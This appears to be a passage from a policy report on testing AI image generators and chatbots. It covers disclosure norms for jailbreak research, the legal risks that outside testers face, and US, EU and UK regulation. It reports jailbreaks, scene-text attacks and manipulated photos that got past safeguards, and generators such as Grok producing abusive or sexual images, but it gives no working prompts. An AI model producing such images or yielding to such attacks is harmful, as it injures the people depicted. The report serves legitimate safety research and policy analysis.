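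*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports only combined success rates for the commercial AI agents it tested, and withholds the rest until every affected vendor has had notice and a standard period for repairs. The usual difficulty with such periods is that a jailbreak may have no equivalent of a software patch, which lets the details of a flaw be published with little harm to people who have installed it. The researchers who reported the text weakness to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described such findings as "inherently complex to fix" and were still withholding details months later.

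*REPRO* (2026) didn't notify vendors before submission. It argues that vendors already knew about the forbidden behaviours, which came from public test sets, and that its techniques came from published work. The first argument is not very convincing, because a company can know that people ask for weapons instructions without knowing which prompts get past its filters. *REPRO* withholds the full set of successful attacks and offers it to any affected vendor that asks, but a vendor has to know about the paper to ask.

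The company needs the prompt, as does someone independent who can check the repair, but newspaper readers can understand that a safeguard failed without seeing it. Giving the prompts privately to the company and the independent checker, and publishing only the dates, number of attempts and results, would preserve most of the public benefit. The public would still depend on the company's willingness to act, but a journalist's enquiry can help without the prompt being published, as it did in June.

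### The legal position of outside testers

OpenAI's policies prohibit attempts to bypass its safeguards, so a tester who looks for weaknesses may be violating those policies even if they report everything to the company. The company can close the tester's account, which also ends the study. Researchers can reduce the risk to other people by using their own test accounts, as *Defusing Explosive Prompts* did, but this doesn't give them OpenAI's permission.

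Breaking a company's terms isn't automatically a crime. In the United States, the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. That policy doesn't prevent a private lawsuit or an account ban. It also covers only work on security flaws, and a picture that breaks a content rule may not count as a security flaw.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other academic and independent researchers proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test companies' systems in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Companies would promise not to sue them and not to suspend their accounts for this work. The second promise may matter more for image generators, because a ban is much more likely than a lawsuit. It is also harder to make, because people who want abusive pictures could claim to be researchers. A company would need some way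 to identify genuine researchers, such as registration in advance or review by a university.

A company's promise cannot make it legal to create child sexual abuse images. US law has no general exception for safety testing, only a narrow defence for people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy or report them. British law also treats a realistic generated picture of abuse as an illegal image. An outsider who tested a generator's safeguards by requesting such an image could commit a serious crime if the generator produced one.

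In November 2025, the British government proposed changing this by letting ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test models for this ability, subject to safeguards. Models could then be tested before release instead of after children have been harmed, but a university group or journalist without authorisation would still not be protected.

Outsiders therefore mostly study pictures that are already public. According to Malwarebytes, the nonprofit AI Forensics gathered 50,000 posts that asked Grok for pictures and 20,000 of the resulting images, and passed some to French regulators as possible child abuse material. This method works only where a generator posts its output in public, so it can't measure what ChatGPT produces in private conversations.

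Testing can also distress the people who do it. Jim Nightingale, who found the ChatGPT weakness for Mindgard, said the pictures left him "shaken, and in tears". *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* used automated judges for its main results and limited each researcher's manual review to about 560 safety-related samples. This protects the researchers but makes the results somewhat less accurate, since automated judges make the mistakes described in the previous section.

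### Rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The main laws that apply to these services regulate different things, and most say more about spreading illegal pictures than about testing a generator:

| Law | Testing | Reports to authorities | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not required | Not required | Platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request |
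| US: child abuse reporting law | Not required | Providers must report apparent child abuse material they become aware of | Not its main purpose |
| EU: AI Act | Required for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents involving those models | Not required |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Yearly risk assessments and audits for the largest platforms and search engines | Risk and audit reports, but not every failed safeguard | Platforms must act on notices of illegal content |
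| UK: Online Safety Act | Risk assessments, but no general duty to attack a generator | No general duty to report failed safeguards | Platforms must quickly remove illegal content they know about |

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty applies to services that mainly host material from users, so it clearly covers a social network such as X but may not cover a generator that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it. The law's criminal penalties apply to publishing such pictures or threatening to, not to generating them alone.

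California has required developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. The law is about catastrophes, such as a model helping to cause mass deaths, so an image generator producing a fake nude of someone's classmate wouldn't meet its definition of a critical safety incident.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of testing this report describes. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class based mainly on the computation used in training, must carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. But not every image generator belongs to this class, and the EU's voluntary code of practice doesn't include sexual images among the four risks it always requires companies to examine, which are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons;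 cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people.

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to ban AI systems that make child abuse images or intimate pictures of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. The agreed ban also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such pictures, so it could affect general-purpose generators as well as "nudify" apps. This gives providers a strong reason to test their systems, although a court or regulator will have to decide which measures count as reasonable.

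In the UK, creating an intimate picture of an adult without their consent, or asking someone to create one, has been a crime since February 2026. The Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covers services where users share content, search services and pornography sites. It applies to Grok's posts on X, but may not apply to a chatbot that generates a picture for one user without searching the web or letting users share the result.

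Companies have made voluntary commitments that go somewhat further. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) covers 11 companies that agreed to follow child-safety principles and report on their progress, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, but not xAI or Midjourney. In a letter to US senator Jeanne Shaheen, OpenAI wrote that it compares uploaded images with fingerprints from Take It Down, a service for removing sexual images of minors (unrelated to the law of the same name). Customers who meet strict requirements can be exempt from this check. The check can block known images, but it won't catch a clothed photo from a school website, because the service won't have its fingerprint.

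None of these laws specifically bans altering a photo to mislead image search, or requires a company to report such an attack. The closest is the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest search engines, including Google and Bing, to consider how intentional manipulation of their service affects major risks to society. That duty could cover altered photos that help spread false election claims. It almost certainly wouldn't cover a seller altering a photo to move one armchair above another in the results, though laws on fraud and unfair competition might. The AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name, but only in its rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or policing, and ordinary image search isn't one of them.
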